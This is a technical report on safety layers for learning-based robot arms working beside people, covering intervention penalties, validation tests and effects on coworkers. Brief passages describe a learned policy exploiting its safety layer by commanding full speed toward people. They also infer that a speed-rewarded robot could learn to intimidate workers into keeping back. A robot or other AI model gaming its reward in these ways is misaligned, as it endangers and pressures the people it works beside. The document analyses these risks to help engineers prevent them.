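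The unprotected policy's reward may have been poorly designed. The policy received −1 for each action until the arm reached the goal, and a collision ended the episode without a penalty. As in the earlier example, colliding early can then score better than running out of time. But Thumm and Althoff also tried a large collision penalty and a policy that acted more often, and neither helped. The collision rates come from one recorded movement pattern with varied starting positions and times, so they are not estimates for a factory. They do show that the policy was nowhere near safe enough without the safety layer.

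### Replacing risky actions before the arm has to brake

An approved stop can be abrupt, and the arm then takes time to restart. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such stops rarer. In their simulated reaching task near a person, 2.5% of the policy's actions triggered a safety stop, and up to 7.5% did early in training. At five actions a second, 2.5% is one stop every 8 s.

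They added an earlier check that runs before the arm starts an action and tests the whole action plus a stop after it. If the action fails, the software changes it in one of two ways. Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes. Proactive projection keeps the intended direction but shortens the move or, if the person could already reach the arm, moves the arm to the nearest clear point. If neither method finds an acceptable action, the software uses a neutral one and leaves the original layer to stop the arm if necessary.

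Replacement and projection both cut safety stops to about 0.25% of actions, or one every 80 s at the same action rate. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. On a real Schunk arm, both methods let the robot move away from the person, and it moved more smoothly and stopped less often. In a separate navigation task, projection worked better because random replacement often found no acceptable action.

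The 0.25% figure includes only safety stops. Replacing an action also overrides the policy, and the policy can come to depend on these corrections. A coworker may find a randomly chosen movement harder to anticipate than a pause. Projection is therefore the better starting point for a shared cell, even if it makes work slightly slower.

### Penalising interventions

A simpler method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the safety layer intervenes. Thumm and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a simulated point robot that had to reach buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot prioritised avoiding interventions over everything else, and its task performance collapsed.

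The example cell shows how this can happen. Braking from 1.5 m/s to a standstill and accelerating again costs 0.6 s, or 12 reward steps at 20 steps a second, even with no waiting. The direct path costs 28 steps and the detour 32. If the detour never triggers an intervention, it scores better when

p(12 + P) > 4

where p is the chance of an intervention on the direct path and P is the added penalty. Without a penalty, the policy should take the detour when p exceeds 33%. A penalty of 1 lowers this only to 31%, so the behaviour hardly changes. A penalty of 388 lowers it to 1%. But if a person is so close that even the detour has a chance of more than 17% of an intervention, standing still until a 100-step time-out now scores better than moving.

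A suitable penalty may lie in between, but the right value depends on how often people come near the robot, which can change from shift to shift. Constrained training would adjust the penalty automatically, but in the reaching task it failed to produce a policy that both performed well and triggered few stops, even after an extensive search for good settings.

Another option is to reward the speed that the safety system allows, as *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* does when choosing tasks. A mild slowdown then lowers the reward less than a full stop does, whereas a fixed penalty is the same for both. That method has not been tried on a policy that controls the arm's motion directly.

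### Policies that depend on the layer

Suppose a worker stands one metre from the example arm, where SSM permits 0.56 m/s, and the layer reduces any faster command to that speed. Commands of 0.6 and 1.5 m/s then produce the same motion and earn the same reward, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection (2025)* calls action aliasing. Because training does not favour the slower command, the policy may learn to command full speed towards a person, so that the layer has to slow the arm.

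A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the difference. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested such a penalty on a simulated drone that followed a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. They then flew each trained policy with the safety layer on and off. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with layer | Score without layer | Abruptness of commands |
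|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| Layer, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Layer, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Layer, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Layer, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

With the two smallest weights, the policies flew well only while the layer corrected them. A weight of 10 removed most of this dependence and halved the abruptness, but lowered the score by about 1%. Even so, every policy broke the limits when flown without the layer, and at a weight of 10 the scores varied much more from flight to flight without it.

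These results are more encouraging than those for the point robot, perhaps because a penalty based on the size of the correction is very small for small corrections. But the drone's limits were fixed, and a person's movements could make large corrections unavoidable, so the best penalty weight for an arm in a shared cell might be quite different.

A policy that depends on the safety layer is more dangerous when the layer fails partially than when it fails completely, because a complete failure should stop the arm. If the person-tracking sensors miss someone, the layer will approve motions it should block. A policy that has learned to keep clear of people, and whose own camera detects the person, may still avoid them, but one that depends on the layer may drive the arm straight at them. An engineer can test for this dependence in simulation by switching off the layer, replaying recorded human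 movements and counting how often the arm would have hit someone.

#### Whether the policy loses anything

Some researchers argue that no penalty is needed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained and used with the same ideal layer can achieve as much long-run reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. An ideal layer leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available during training. The layer replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no policy can do better by proposing unsafe actions.

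A layer that can only brake along the planned path is not ideal in this sense, because it blocks some actions that would be safe if the arm could dodge. By the same reasoning, the policy can still match the best behaviour the layer allows, but that may be slower than the best safe behaviour.

Oh and colleagues tested their result with a simulated car among fixed obstacles. A layer that simulated each action through to a stop allowed no violations during training. A layer that used a learned safety estimate allowed some, but fewer than the methods without a layer. Methods with either layer scored at least as well as those without one. This supports simulating the complete stop instead of relying on a network's estimate, at least when the simulation is accurate.

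Later work takes the same approach. *FAITH (2026)* trains the policy through the layer, with no safety term in the task reward, so that the policy adapts to interventions. But the layer is also learned and could be wrong in unfamiliar situations. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a learned layer to train four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to get past the other. Their robots won more often than those trained with eight other safe-training methods, and also faced a human opponent in tests.

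The proof concerns only the reward. This is awkward for a shared cell, because if the reward counts only time, the best safe policy is the fastest one the safety layer permits.

### Safety layers for demonstrated motions

The 2022 layer accepted one target at a time. Newer policies, including vision-language-action models, output a sequence of movements several times a second, and stopping after each movement would make them very slow. They are also trained on demonstrations recorded without safety slowdowns, so an intervention can put the robot in a situation the training data didn't cover.

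*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) adapts the layer to both problems. Its software turns the whole sequence into one smooth path and slows or stops the arm along it. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow arm looks much like a fast one to it. The layer can check the motion 1,000 times a second.

The safety layer was tested on a real Franka arm in three tasks. In sorting, the robot and a person took blocks from the same table, and the layer allowed no contact. The other two tasks were taking a block from a person's hand and putting a fork into a mouth, and in both the layer allowed contact below an energy limit. The measured feeding trials used a printed face. Each table row covers 30 runs with the layer and 30 without.

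| Task and policy | Success without layer | Success with layer | Time in an unsafe state without layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The differences in success amount to a single run, so the layer had essentially no effect on success. The arm was never in an unsafe state with the layer, but entered one in every run without it. "Unsafe" here means that the arm was moving too fast to stop or slow down before a possible contact, not that it hit someone.

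This is a clear advance on the 2022 experiments because it covers real hardware and policies that work from camera images. But the layer still needs reliable measurements of the person's position, and the trials are too few to reveal rare sensing failures.

The smoothing software also made the arm faster. With nobody nearby, sorting took 21.7 s instead of 25.2 s, and the gripper's average speed rose by 13%. A safety layer can include its own cycle-time optimisation. When someone approaches, the check limits the arm's speed, but the arm may start braking from a higher speed.

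#### Stopping on the path or moving away

Römer and colleagues also compared braking along the path with a common method that pushes the arm away from the person. Sorting succeeded in 80% of runs with braking and 43% with pushing. Pushing often moved the arm to positions that weren't in the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble recovering.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, found the opposite when the arm worked around fixed obstacles. Their safety layer scales down risky movements and, when it can't confirm a safe region in time, moves the arm towards the middle of the free space. In a simulated task of picking cans from a cluttered bin, the arm succeeded 66% of the time with this layer and 73% without it. When they replaced the retreat with a stop, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

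The two results are consistent if what matters is how long the obstacle stays. Waiting on the path works well when a person reaches in for a block and soon leaves, but an arm that only stops may wait forever for a fixed obstacle to clear. A worker who leans over the fixture for a minute is closer to the fixed obstacle. Römer and colleagues leave obstacles that stay in place to future work.

Retreating can also lead to repeated approaches. On a real arm, Beaudin and colleagues' layer sometimes pushed the robot away from an obstacle while the policy drove it back, over and over. Successful runs took 97 s on average, compared with 54 s without the layer, although the arm hit the obstacle every time without it. Repeated approaches like these would encroach on a person nearby even if each one passed the check.

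Intervention rates from different layers are not directly comparable. Beaudin and colleagues report interventions in 54% of time steps in simulation, compared with the 2.5% in the 2023 reaching task, but they count every small reduction near an obstacle, while the 2023 figure includes only safety stops. A rising rate is a useful warning only when the layer and the counting method stay the same.

### What the guarantee leaves open

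The SSM version guarantees that the arm will be at rest before contact, but does not specify how hard it will brake, how close it will wait or where it will stop.

The method is efficient partly because the arm can brake hard. In the 2022 experiments, the joints accelerated at no more than 2 rad/s² in normal motion but could brake at 10 rad/s² in a safety stop. Stopping from the top joint speed of 2 rad/s therefore took about 0.2 s instead of 1 s. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m in 0.2 s and 2 m in 1 s. If braking were also limited to 2 rad/s², the arm would have to start slowing while the person was at least 1.6 m farther away.

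A reward based only on time also favours keeping the arm at the edge of the permitted region. Suppose the example arm is waiting for a worker to move, and could either stay where it is or back off by 30 cm at 0.5 m/s. Backing off adds 0.6 s to the cycle, because the arm has to return once the way is clear. According to Thumm and colleagues, safety layers of this kind can let an arm keep working with a person about 0.2 m away.

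The arm may also stop in the worker's way. In the 2022 experiments, an episode ended when the person walked into the stopped arm. If the training software added no further penalties after that, the policy could score better by being walked into than by running out of time, so the reward may have encouraged it to stop in the person's path. The paper doesn't report such behaviour. Wu and colleagues show that a policy can learn to block someone without breaking its safety rule, though blocking the opponent was the aim in their game.

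#### Whether these are only matters of comfort

One could reasonably argue that hard braking, hovering and blocking matter only for comfort and efficiency once the safety layer has excluded injury. This is largely true of an occasional hard stop some distance from the worker, since a harsh stop that prevents contact is better than a gentle one that doesn't.

The safety layer gives less assurance when an arm blocks the way, because it rules out contact with a moving arm but not every injury. By the earlier spring formula, someone who walked chest-first into the stationary example arm at 1.6 m/s would experience a force of about 840 N, three times the limit for brief contact. A fixed post would be at least as hard, but people know where it is and are more likely to walk into an arm that has just stopped across a familiar route, especially if they are carrying a part.

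Hovering at the edge of the permitted region also makes safety depend more on the layer's assumptions. At 250 checks a second, the layer makes 900,000 an hour. Suppose the error in the person's measured position exceeds its stated bound once in a million checks, and that this matters only when the arm is at the edge. An arm that spends 1% of its time there would meet such an error about once in 111 hours, compared with about once in four hours for an arm that spends 30% of its time there. This is a thirtyfold increase in exposure, although most of these errors would not lead to contact and real errors tend to come in clusters.

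Efficiency can also affect safety. People defeat safeguards that get in their way, so they may switch off a safety layer that interrupts the work every few seconds, even if its mathematical guarantee holds.

The guarantee is a good reason to use the safety layer, but the engineer still has to specify how the arm should behave within the layer's limits. One simple addition is a small penalty for time spent close to the worker. In the waiting example, a penalty of 0.2 per step at 20 steps a second would make backing off the better choice whenever the wait was likely to exceed about 4 s. For shorter waits the arm would stay where it was, so the cell would lose little time. The safety layer would check the retreat like any other motion.

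## Measuring the effect on the coworker

A robot cell can pass every safety calculation and still crowd the worker, because the limits apply to single moments. The force limit caps how hard one contact may be, and the separation distance caps how fast the arm may move at a given distance from the worker. Neither reflects how often the arm passes or how many times the worker has to hold back a hand. The standards also leave out mental workload, fatigue and stress, as Pereira, Arruda and colleagues point out in *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026).

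Suppose the example cell relies on PFL alone, and the arm can neither reach the worker's head nor trap a hand. The free-chest limit then allows 0.54 m/s. The gripper pad from the earlier calculation raises this to 0.76 m/s without making a blow press any harder. Suppose also that the nearest part of the worker is 1.1 m away as the arm passes. The separation formula requires a gap of 0.97 m at the old speed, so the arm could have stopped before the worker reached it. At the new speed it requires 1.20 m, and contact becomes possible for about 70% of each move. The worker is therefore more exposed, even though the cell still meets every limit.

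### What to log before and after tuning

Six measures cover most of the robot's effects on a coworker. All of them need a sensor that tracks the worker's whole body, including the hands, and a clock shared with the robot's controller.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Gap | Smallest distance between any part of the arm and any part of the worker, sampled while the arm moves. Report the median and the 5th percentile. |
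| Speed towards the worker | Highest speed of any point on the arm towards the nearest part of the worker, counting only the arm's own motion. Report the 95th percentile for each half-metre band of gap. |
| Time with contact possible | Share of all samples in which the gap is smaller than the protective separation distance for the arm's current speed. |
| Interventions per hour | Number of times the safety system starts to slow or stop the arm, divided by hours of operation. Count full stops separately. |
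| Worker waiting time | Seconds per joint cycle in which the worker has nothing left to do until the robot finishes something. |
| Giving way | Times per hour that the worker stops or pulls back from available work as the arm comes near, then resumes once it has passed. |

Giving way is the hardest to compute. Software can flag moments when a worker's hand, on its way to a part, reverses or slows below 5 cm/s while the arm approaches within 1.5 m, then continues within three seconds of the arm moving away. These thresholds are a starting point, and somebody should check a sample of flagged moments against video. People also pause for reasons unrelated to the robot, so subtracting the rate of similar pauses when the arm is stationary gives a fairer figure.

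Under SSM, the time during which contact is possible should be zero, and any other value suggests a fault in the safety system. A more useful measure under SSM is the share of time in which the gap between robot and coworker exceeds the required distance by less than 10 cm, because this share rises when the arm stays just beyond that distance.

A larger gap between the arm and the worker is reassuring only if the robot created it. If a faster arm makes the worker step back, the measured distance also increases, and under SSM there are fewer interventions. To separate the two causes, the engineer can replay the arm's new motion against the worker's positions recorded before the tuning. If the measured gap was 1.1 m before the tuning and is still 1.1 m after it, but the replayed gap is 0.9 m, the arm now comes 20 cm closer and the worker has moved back by the same amount.

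This also matters for software that is rewarded for keeping speed scaling high. A worker who learns to stay back lets the arm run faster, so the score improves when the robot intimidates people. This effect is inferred from the objective and has not been observed in an experiment.

A simple before-and-after comparison would also overstate the tuning's benefit, because people get quicker with practice. Alternating the old and new settings over several days, with the same workers and product, largely removes this problem.

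### Robot cycle and joint cycle

Suppose the robot in the padded-gripper case makes two moves for each part and spends another 4 s gripping and releasing. Meanwhile, the worker does 9.9 s of handwork on the same part. The two exchange parts once per cycle, so the joint cycle takes as long as the slower of them needs. Suppose also that the worker hesitates for half a second before reaching for the next component on one in ten of the arm's passes at the old speed and six in ten at the new speed.

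| | Arm at 0.54 m/s | Arm at 0.76 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves | 4.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Gripping and releasing | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Robot cycle, without waiting | 8.9 s | 7.8 s |
| Worker's handwork | 9.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Giving way | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| Joint cycle | 10.0 s | 10.5 s |
| Robot waiting | 1.1 s | 2.7 s |
| Parts per hour | 360 | 343 |

The robot's cycle is 13% shorter, yet the cell makes 17 fewer parts an hour. The pause rates are invented, but the change could not have raised output whatever they were, because the worker was already slower than the robot. With 1.1 s to spare in each cycle, the arm could have slowed to 0.42 m/s without delaying the worker.

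If the worker needed only 7 s for each part, the robot would set the joint cycle time, which would fall from 8.9 to 7.8 s. The worker's extra pauses would then fall within the time spent waiting for the robot and would not show up in the output figures, so measuring them requires directly logging each time the worker gives way.

A robot arm can slow down near a coworker without reducing their joint output. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 16 people assembled Lego models beside an arm and handed them over. One version of the robot always ran at the highest speed the task allowed. The other slowed in steps as the person came nearer, down to 30% of that speed, and steered away at very close range. It averaged 67% of the fixed robot's speed, which the paper treats as a possible productivity loss of about 33%. If the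 robot set the pace, the delay would be larger than that figure suggests, because covering the same distance at 67% of the speed takes 49% longer. In this task, however, both versions collected a model every 35 s because the researchers had built in a waiting buffer.

Participants reported a lower workload with the adaptive robot and felt safer beside it. They knew in advance how it would behave, so their expectations may explain some of this. The researchers also recorded average pupil size as a sign of mental load. It shrank as people moved away from the robot but did not differ significantly overall between the two versions.

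### Whether keeping clear speeds up the team

In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), participants did a shared task with a robot that planned its motion around them and with one that took the shortest path. With the human-aware robot, they finished 5.57% faster, kept 15.1% more distance from it, and felt safer and more comfortable. Human idle time fell by 2.96% and robot idle time by 17.3%.

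The most informative figure is the 19.9% increase in simultaneous motion by the person and the robot. The distance between them also grew, so the robot's paths probably got in people's way less often. If people had only been taking turns with the robot, the distance would have grown but simultaneous motion would have fallen. The gain for the team is real but modest, at about half a second in a 10 s joint cycle.

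Zanella and colleagues cite a much larger figure, an 85% reduction in idle time when people work with human-aware robots, but the comparison is with all-human teams. An engineer therefore cannot use it to estimate what keeping clear of the coworker would add to a cell that already has a robot.

The planning experiments described earlier are consistent with this, though more clearly for the robot than for the person. Learned delays shortened the laptop-disassembly job for the whole team. Faroni and colleagues' robot finished sooner when it kept farther away from people, but the people beside it did not work significantly faster.

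Distance alone may have little effect on output. Pereira and colleagues had people work at elbow's length and at arm's length from a robot, and found no overall difference in mental workload. Kato and Arai's *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators* used physiological measures and found more emotional stress at closer distances. Both results could hold if a close robot is unpleasant without being distracting, though the studies also used different robots and tasks.

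Workers seem to work faster when they know where the arm will go. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) points out that motion planned only to reach a goal without collisions is fine for a robot alone, but a coworker watches the motion and draws conclusions from it. Koppenborg, Lungfiel and colleagues (2013) measured the effect of predictability in a virtual reality experiment, reported in *Auswirkung von Autonomie und Geschwindigkeit in der virtuellen Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*. In it, 28 people did a production task while also inspecting workpieces that a simulated industrial robot held up to them. For half of them the robot repeated the same paths, and for the other half it often changed direction unpredictably.

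Correct inspections took 4.3 s on average with the predictable robot and 4.9 s with the unpredictable one. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and there was no difference in the production task. A later article from the same group, *Effects of movement speed and predictability in human–robot collaboration* (2017), again reports worse performance when the path was less predictable.

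If the effect is real, it is a drawback of some planners that save the robot time. Software that recalculates the path five times a second, or picks the next task from a prediction the worker cannot see, may make the arm harder to anticipate. In the example cell, if one inspection per part took 0.6 s longer, the worker would lose more time than the robot gains on a single padded-gripper move. A planner can limit the effect by choosing among a few familiar routes.

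### What faster motion does to people

Koppenborg and colleagues also varied the robot's speed, as did two newer experiments. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025) had people pick up virtual objects across a table from a virtual arm, in a room with projected walls. Pereira and colleagues used a real Sawyer arm that took cans from participants, who had to check the expiry dates and set the cans out in order.

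| Experiment | People | Arm speeds | Strain at higher speed | Performance at higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koppenborg and colleagues | 28 | 0.75 and 1.40 m/s | Workload score rose from 40.7 to 44.7 | No effect reported |
| Haney and colleagues | 56 | 60, 120 and 180 degrees per second | Workload score rose from 38.2 to 40.8 and 47.5; fear from 1.18 to 1.33 and 1.67 on a scale of 1 to 6 | Task time and idle time unchanged |
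| Pereira and colleagues | 25, of whom 21 analysed | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m/s | Workload higher at 0.9 m/s than at either lower speed | More errors |

All three studies found more strain at higher robot speeds, but only with the real arm was higher speed linked to worse work. Pacing may explain the difference. Pereira and colleagues' robot handled the same cans as the participants, so a faster arm probably pushed them to work faster too. Haney and colleagues gave the person and the robot five objects each, and neither had to wait for the other.

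Even there, people felt rushed. Workload rose by 9.3 points from the slowest arm speed to the fastest, and 6.2 of those points came from the questionnaire's item on time pressure. Frustration fell as the arm sped up. In a UR5 experiment that Hostettler and colleagues cite, participants also felt they had to keep up with a faster robot. *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024) compared a low and a high speed of a two-armed YuMi robot with 25 people. Participants believed they were more productive at the high speed but had a higher workload.

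A firm could therefore remove some of the strain without slowing the arm by keeping a small stock of parts between the robot and the worker, so that the worker no longer has to match the arm's rhythm. This would not help with the rise in fear, which is more likely to come from the motion itself.

Pereira and colleagues used a statistical test meant for separate groups, although each person worked under all six combinations of speed and distance, so their p-values are only approximate. Brain activity rose when people started work but did not differ clearly between the six combinations. Haney and colleagues cite a 2024 assembly experiment by Gervasi and others that found no effect of speed on workload or perceived safety. Higher strain at high speed is still the more common result, and the speed at which it starts probably depends on the arm and the job. Pereira and colleagues found no difference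 between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, but workload was higher at 0.9 m/s. The padded gripper would raise the example arm's speed from just above 0.5 m/s to about 0.7 m/s.

In Haney and colleagues' experiment, the arm's size affected performance more than its speed did. People finished in 15.1 s beside the smallest arm and were idle for 7.6 s of that, compared with 16.5 s and 8.3 s beside the medium one. They also moved their hands more slowly beside the smallest arm. The researchers suggest that a larger arm may have forced people to reach faster to avoid it, which is close to what giving way is meant to capture. The table layout was also different for the smallest arm, which may explain part of the difference.

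*Collaborative Meat Processing in Virtual Reality* (2018) tested large industrial robots in virtual reality and found that people preferred a robot that slowed gradually as it approached to one that came in faster and braked abruptly. Time-optimal controllers such as Fujii and Pham's produce the faster approach and abrupt braking that these people disliked, and their preference would not show up in any of the safety calculations.

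### Comfort or lowered caution

People get used to fast robots. In a study by Haney and colleagues, each participant completed 27 trials, over which ratings of fear, surprise and workload fell and trust rose. The order of conditions was random, so the change was not due to slow trials coming last. Even at the highest speed, which exceeded the limit in current robot standards, the average fear rating was near the bottom of the scale.

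An engineer could fairly conclude that early complaints about a faster arm will fade. The participants also moved their hands faster as the trials went on. Some of that must be ordinary practice at picking up blocks, and some may be well-founded confidence in an arm that had never surprised them, but they may also have stopped guarding against the arm. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no trials without a robot and did not record collisions. The participants also knew that a virtual arm could not hurt them.

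In a force-limited cell, a quicker reach makes any contact harder, because the speed of the hand adds to the speed of the arm. Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), a worker who no longer waits for the arm to pass will make the robot slow or stop more often, and the cell will depend more on its sensors to keep the worker safe.

Fading complaints are also weak evidence of comfort because a worker who dislikes the robot may have to stay and may give up mentioning it. People in a laboratory, by contrast, can leave at any time with little consequence, as *But where are you going*, a study of mobile robots in industry, points out. Most of the trials described here lasted minutes, but Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023) warn that whole shifts in close contact with a robot may bring new hazards of mental strain. They propose monitoring stress, workload and fatigue over shifts of repetitive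 assembly.

Logs can help distinguish greater comfort from reduced caution if the robot's settings stay fixed for a few weeks. If fear ratings fall while the gap, the number of glances at the arm and the rate of interventions stay the same, the worker is probably more comfortable and no less careful. If the worker glances at the arm less often and their own movements cause more interventions, they have probably become less careful.

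Flinching can be measured without relying on workers' reports. *PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have used involuntary movements to set robot speeds. But flinches would become rarer whether a worker had grown comfortable or had stopped paying attention. A better check is how long a worker takes to notice a harmless change, such as the arm pausing in an unusual place. If that time grows from week to week, a low fear rating should not count as a reason to speed up the arm.

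### Adjusting the robot to the worker

Some systems try to measure the worker's state during the job and adjust the robot's motion in response. Lagomarsino and colleagues estimate stress from heart-rate variability and from frantic movements seen by a camera, then set the robot's motion to a compromise between the quickest and the smoothest. Their system also estimates attention and mental effort from images, and enlarges the safety zones around someone who is distracted or under heavy mental load. The researchers tested the system with several people in two manual tasks, and report that it limited workload and stress while improving productivity.

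Heart rate is a slow measure of stress. In pilot tests with a smartwatch, Hostettler and colleagues found that heart-rate variability took one to two minutes to settle after stress, and decided against using it in real time. With a 10 s joint cycle, the arm would pass the worker 12 to 24 times before the reading settled. Lagomarsino and colleagues added the camera partly because physiological measures had detected stress too late in their earlier work.

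Any system that speeds up when the worker seems calm has a more serious weakness, because it can encroach further as the worker gets used to it. The readings improve, the arm speeds up, and the worker gets used to the new speed as well. An engineer can prevent this by having the system use the readings only to slow the arm below its approved speed, never to exceed it.

#### Asking the worker

Another approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is to ask people directly and train the robot on their answers. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 publications, selected from 199 records, that measured effects on both the person and the robot. Half measured satisfaction or mental load, but only one measured trust and only one measured perceived safety. Many had fewer than 25 participants.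 The evidence is therefore still far from showing that the method makes a coworker safer.

Their own experiment tested when to ask people for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates that a humanoid robot delivered and took away. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single question about whether the robot had kept sufficient distance. The question appeared after every third crate for 21 people, while the other 23 opened it whenever they liked. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt, and the researchers compared those scores with the ratings.

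| | Prompted | Worker chooses when |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share positive | 93% | 78% |
| Match with how safe people felt | Weaker | Stronger |

Prompting collected more answers for no measurable extra effort, but the answers were less informative about how people felt. By these averages, each person gave about 0.6 negative ratings when prompted and 1.2 when rating was voluntary, even though people rated far less often when it was voluntary. A robot trained on the prompted answers would have learned that its distances were almost always fine. The voluntary ratings may also have corresponded better to the robot's closest approaches to the person, though the evidence for this was weak.

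Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt appeared as a delivery was completed, which may have encouraged a positive answer. The question was also ambiguous, since the robots stopped automatically within a metre of anyone and so always kept "sufficient" distance in one sense. The robots did not learn from the ratings or change their behaviour during the experiment. The results therefore concern the quality of the feedback, and cannot show whether adapting to it would make anyone safer or shorten the joint cycle. The robots were also walking humanoids, which are quite different from a bench-mounted arm.

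For a shared cell, the finding supports giving the worker a button to press when the arm comes too close, and logging the gap and speed over the preceding few seconds. A lack of presses should not count as approval. The researchers excluded four more people because they gave no feedback at all, and someone with both hands on a part may be unable to press anything. Workers also need to be able to press the button without fear of blame. If managers can see who pressed it and how much output was lost at the slower setting, the workers with most to report may stop pressing it.

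## Validating the cell and approving later speed changes

An integrator validates a cell by assessing its risks and testing how the robot stops, how hard it can press and where the sensors detect people. The integrator then records the settings under which the cell passed. A later speed change can invalidate some of the results without affecting others, so whoever approves the change has to know what each result depended on.

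### Assessing the whole application

The risk assessment comes first because it determines what to test. Muttray and colleagues say it must cover the robot, tools, workpieces and surroundings. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* gives an example of why the tools matter: in collision experiments at the German Aerospace Center, a lightweight arm carrying sharp tools penetrated deep into soft tissue when its collision detection was off.

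The assessment should also include the cycle time the plant needs. *Les nouvelles technologies*, a guide from the French safety institute INRS (Tihay, Sghaier and colleagues, 2024), starts with analysing the need and agreeing a specification. If the plant mentions only after the tests that it needs a part every seven seconds, somebody will have to shorten the cycle of a cell that has already passed. This seems to happen often. *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, a presentation for the German accident insurer BGHM (Umbreit, 2019), lists excessive speed in clamping zones together with cycle-time problems among the common faults in practice.

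Umbreit's checklist also covers people other than the operator, such as programmers, maintenance staff and visitors. It lists being trapped after a safety stop as a separate hazard, because a stationary arm can still hold a hand against a fixture. The cell therefore needs a button that releases the arm's joints, and workers need to know how to use it.

According to Umbreit, the law did not require outside testing of such a cell, and certification was voluntary. The quality of the validation therefore depends mostly on the integrator.

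### Measuring stopping time and distance

For the stopping test, the engineer runs the arm at the highest speed the safety settings allow, with the heaviest part at full reach, then triggers a stop and measures how long and how far the arm keeps moving. The engineer repeats the test in several postures and uses the worst result to get the reaction time and braking rate for the separation formula.

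The example arm should stop in 0.55 s and 0.35 m from 1.0 m/s, and in 0.75 s and 0.68 m from 1.5 m/s. An engineer who tested only at the lower speed and multiplied the distance by 1.5 would get 0.53 m, which is 15 cm too short because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Triggering the stop with a button bypasses the sensor that would normally detect a person, so the measured time leaves out the sensor's delay. If the scanner accounted for 0.05 s of the example cell's reaction time, a button test would make the separation distance 16 cm too small at top speed. It is better to move an object into the scanner's field and time everything from that moment.

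The stopping test result applies to the brakes in their condition on the day of the test. Umbreit warns that wear can change safety-related values and therefore recommends repeating the force and pressure measurements, alongside the yearly inspection that German rules require. Brake wear is an equally good reason to repeat the stopping test.

### Measuring force and pressure

The force test is necessary wherever the risk assessment allows contact. Umbreit describes a device with a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the body part at risk, for example 75 N/mm. A rubber pad simulates soft tissue, and a thin film records how the pressure spreads. The engineer fixes the device where a hand or arm could get caught and lets the robot drive into it at working speed.

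The engineer compares the peak force during the first half second and the force that remains afterwards, both read from the force curve, with their respective limits. Suppose the example arm approaches its fixture at 0.13 m/s, the calculated speed limit for a clamped hand, and the device still reads 180 N after half a second instead of the permitted 140 N. If force rises in proportion to speed, the engineer has to slow the arm to about 0.10 m/s and measure again.

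This test includes the effects of the motors, the controller and the gripper's real edges, which the spring formula models poorly. It measures force only at the points where somebody placed the device. Because the device cannot recoil, it also overstates the force on a hand that is free to move.

Contact may still hurt some people even if the cell passes. *The influence of contact body size* notes that pain thresholds also vary with body mass and the size of the contact surface. Umbreit recommends that only healthy people operate such cells and that the employer consult the company doctor. This reduces the mismatch between the limits and the workers, but only by excluding the people whom the limits protect least.

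### Checking sensor coverage and recording the settings

To check the sensors, the engineer approaches the arm from every side, walking, reaching and crouching, and notes where the system first responds. In the example cell, it must respond before a hand is 25 cm inside the stop field. The test should include the space behind the fixture and a low approach under the scanner beam.

Such a test can reveal a blind spot only in that day's layout. A trolley parked in front of the scanner the next morning could create a new one. Umbreit also warns that plants usually lack the floor space for the required separation distances. If the walkway falls inside the stop field, the engineer may be tempted to shrink the field until people walking past no longer stop the robot.

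The last step is to record the configuration that passed validation. The record should include the safety settings and their checksum, the measured stopping times and forces, the sensor positions, and the heaviest payload and the gripper used in the tests. It should also include a separate checksum for the task program, because the safety checksum does not cover it. Umbreit tells employers to ask the supplier for the measurement reports, which they will need to change the speed later.

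### Which changes reopen which tests

Umbreit's rule is that the plant should repeat the force and pressure measurements after every conversion, program change or software update. The table narrows this rule using the earlier calculations and adds the other two tests.

| Change | Stopping test | Force and pressure test | Sensor check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher speed | Yes, above the tested speed | Yes, wherever contact is possible | Yes, because the required gap grows |
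| New path | If the arm reaches farther or uses other joints | Yes, at any new contact point | Yes, around the new path |
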